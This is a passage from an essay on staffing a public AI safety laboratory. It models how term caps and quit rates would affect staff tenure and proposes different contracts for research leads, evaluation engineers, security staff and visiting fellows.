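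CERN and EMBL give a rough idea of how often staff leave public laboratories. At CERN's resignation rate of under 2% a year, a nine-year cap would cut the average stay from about 25 years to 8, assuming staff would otherwise retire after 35 years. EMBL's group leaders typically stayed six or seven years in 1994, which fits an *h* of about 0.06 to 0.10 under a nine-year cap, though some probably left because of a poor review.

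A public AI safety body probably loses people faster than CERN, because companies compete harder for its staff. Whether it loses them faster than the companies do is harder to guess, since its staff knew about the lower pay when they joined. An *h* of 0.1 to 0.2 seems reasonable for planning until such a body publishes its figures. At *h* = 0.1, a cap would reduce the average stay from ten years to 5.9, which is still a large effect.

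The resignation rate could also fall. Exame's *Entrar na Anthropic virou passaporte para o clube dos milionários* (2026), a Brazilian article that draws on Axios, reports that some AI researchers expect their high market value to be brief, because AI systems may take over part of their work. They have more reason to move for money now than they will later if the offers stop. A laboratory that judged the cap harmless based on today's resignations could find it much more restrictive by the time anyone reached it.

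### When staff differ

The model treats everyone as equally likely to quit, but some people join a public body for life and others for a couple of years. Suppose half the recruits quit at a rate of 0.05 a year and half at 0.35. After two years, 70% of them would still be there. A director who assumed everyone was alike would calculate *h* as 0.18 and expect the cap to reduce the average stay from 5.6 years to 4.5. It would actually fall from 11.4 years to 5.0, because the cap would mostly remove people who wanted to stay.

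This is a good reason not to conclude from early resignations alone that a cap does no harm. But the example also gives the best argument for a cap in a laboratory with many resignations. If every post were permanent, the people who rarely quit would fill 88% of the posts, although they were only half the recruits. A cap would reduce their share to 73%. Whether that reduction is good depends on whether they stay out of public spirit or because no company wants them, and the director could judge this better from performance reviews than from the quit rate.

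A contract can also affect the quit rate, since people start looking for jobs as an end date approaches. If the rate is 0.05 a year for seven years and rises to 0.3 in the last two years before the cap, the average stay falls only from 7.2 years to 7.0, but the share of recruits who reach the cap falls from 64% to 39%. Counting only expired contracts would therefore underestimate how many people the cap had pushed out.

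### A different contract for each role

The laboratory doesn't have to give everyone the same contract. One possible division of its 200 posts is:

| Role | Posts | Contract | Leave each year at *h* = 0.05 | Leave each year at *h* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research leads | 20 | Nine-year cap, review at year five | 3 | 5 |
| Evaluation engineers | 120 | Permanent | 6 | 24 |
| Security, infrastructure and office staff | 40 | Permanent | 2 | 8 |
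| Visiting fellows | 20 | Two years, with a job to return to | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 200 | | 21 | 47 |

At the low quit rate, about as many people leave as under the mix, but nearly half of them are fellows who always planned to go home. Only about two research leads a year leave because they reach the cap, compared with the 12 staff a year whose contracts end under the mix. About half the staff (51%) have more than nine years' service. These totals exclude leads who leave after a poor review.

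**Research leads** decide what the laboratory studies, so capping how long they can stay does the most to keep its subjects current. If few leads quit, the cap will prevent the same 20 people from choosing the subjects for decades. If many quit, it will affect fewer than one lead a year and do little harm.

In exchange, the laboratory gives up its best leads along with the others, and their teams may lose years of shared work. Exame reports that frequent exits at the AI companies also delay projects and unsettle those who stay. A nine-year term also doesn't help if a lead resigns after two years. Zeki's researchers think DeepMind's tighter publication rules, including a six-month embargo on some papers, may have made it less appealing to people who wanted to publish. DeepMind was also refocusing on products at the time, so it's hard to tell how much the rules mattered. Still, a public laboratory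 that lets its leads publish might keep them longer at no extra cost.

**Evaluation engineers** design the tests and interpret the results. Permanent posts would protect their independence and keep their judgment in the laboratory. If they resign at the rates that SignalFire found at OpenAI, a cap would add little turnover.

The laboratory gives up the ability to shrink the team quickly if AI takes over the work. Anthropic already uses its Claude models to help automate evaluations and safety audits, according to Rai. If half the engineers became unnecessary, resignations alone would take 3.5 years to halve their number at the high quit rate and almost 14 years at the low one.

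*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that the company's hiring managers were putting more emphasis on autonomy and judgment, and less on technical expertise and implementation. Anthropic is an unusual employer and was studying itself, but the finding suggests the laboratory should choose engineers who can take on different work, and write that expectation into their contracts.

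**Security and infrastructure staff** keep unreleased models safe, and a newcomer's mistake could do serious damage. Long security checks are also a reason to make these posts permanent. A six-month clearance would take up 12% of an average stay of 4.2 years but only 2.5% of a stay of 20. However, people who built a system may stop noticing its weaknesses, and at the low quit rate about 26 of the 40 would have more than nine years' service. The laboratory could hire outside specialists on short contracts to attack its systems, although it would then have to show them some of what it was protecting.

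**Visiting fellows** bring in new methods, and 20 posts on two-year terms train 90 people in nine years, which reduces the need for turnover in other posts as a way of training people. But half the fellows are always in their first year, and the laboratory would have to decide whether to show unreleased models to people who will soon return to another employer. Limiting fellows to public models would make the fellowship less attractive.

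Requiring fellows to have a job to return to excludes most recent graduates, who might benefit most from the training. If the laboratory dropped the requirement, a fellowship might give a graduate the experience that employers now want, or it might leave her looking for a second junior job when there are few. Wilmers and colleagues found that junior technical posts made up a shrinking share of Anthropic's hiring, and SignalFire estimated that new graduates were only 7% of recruits at the largest technology companies. The laboratory could reserve some of the 120 engineering posts for former fellows, but then it would have fewer to offer experienced engineers.
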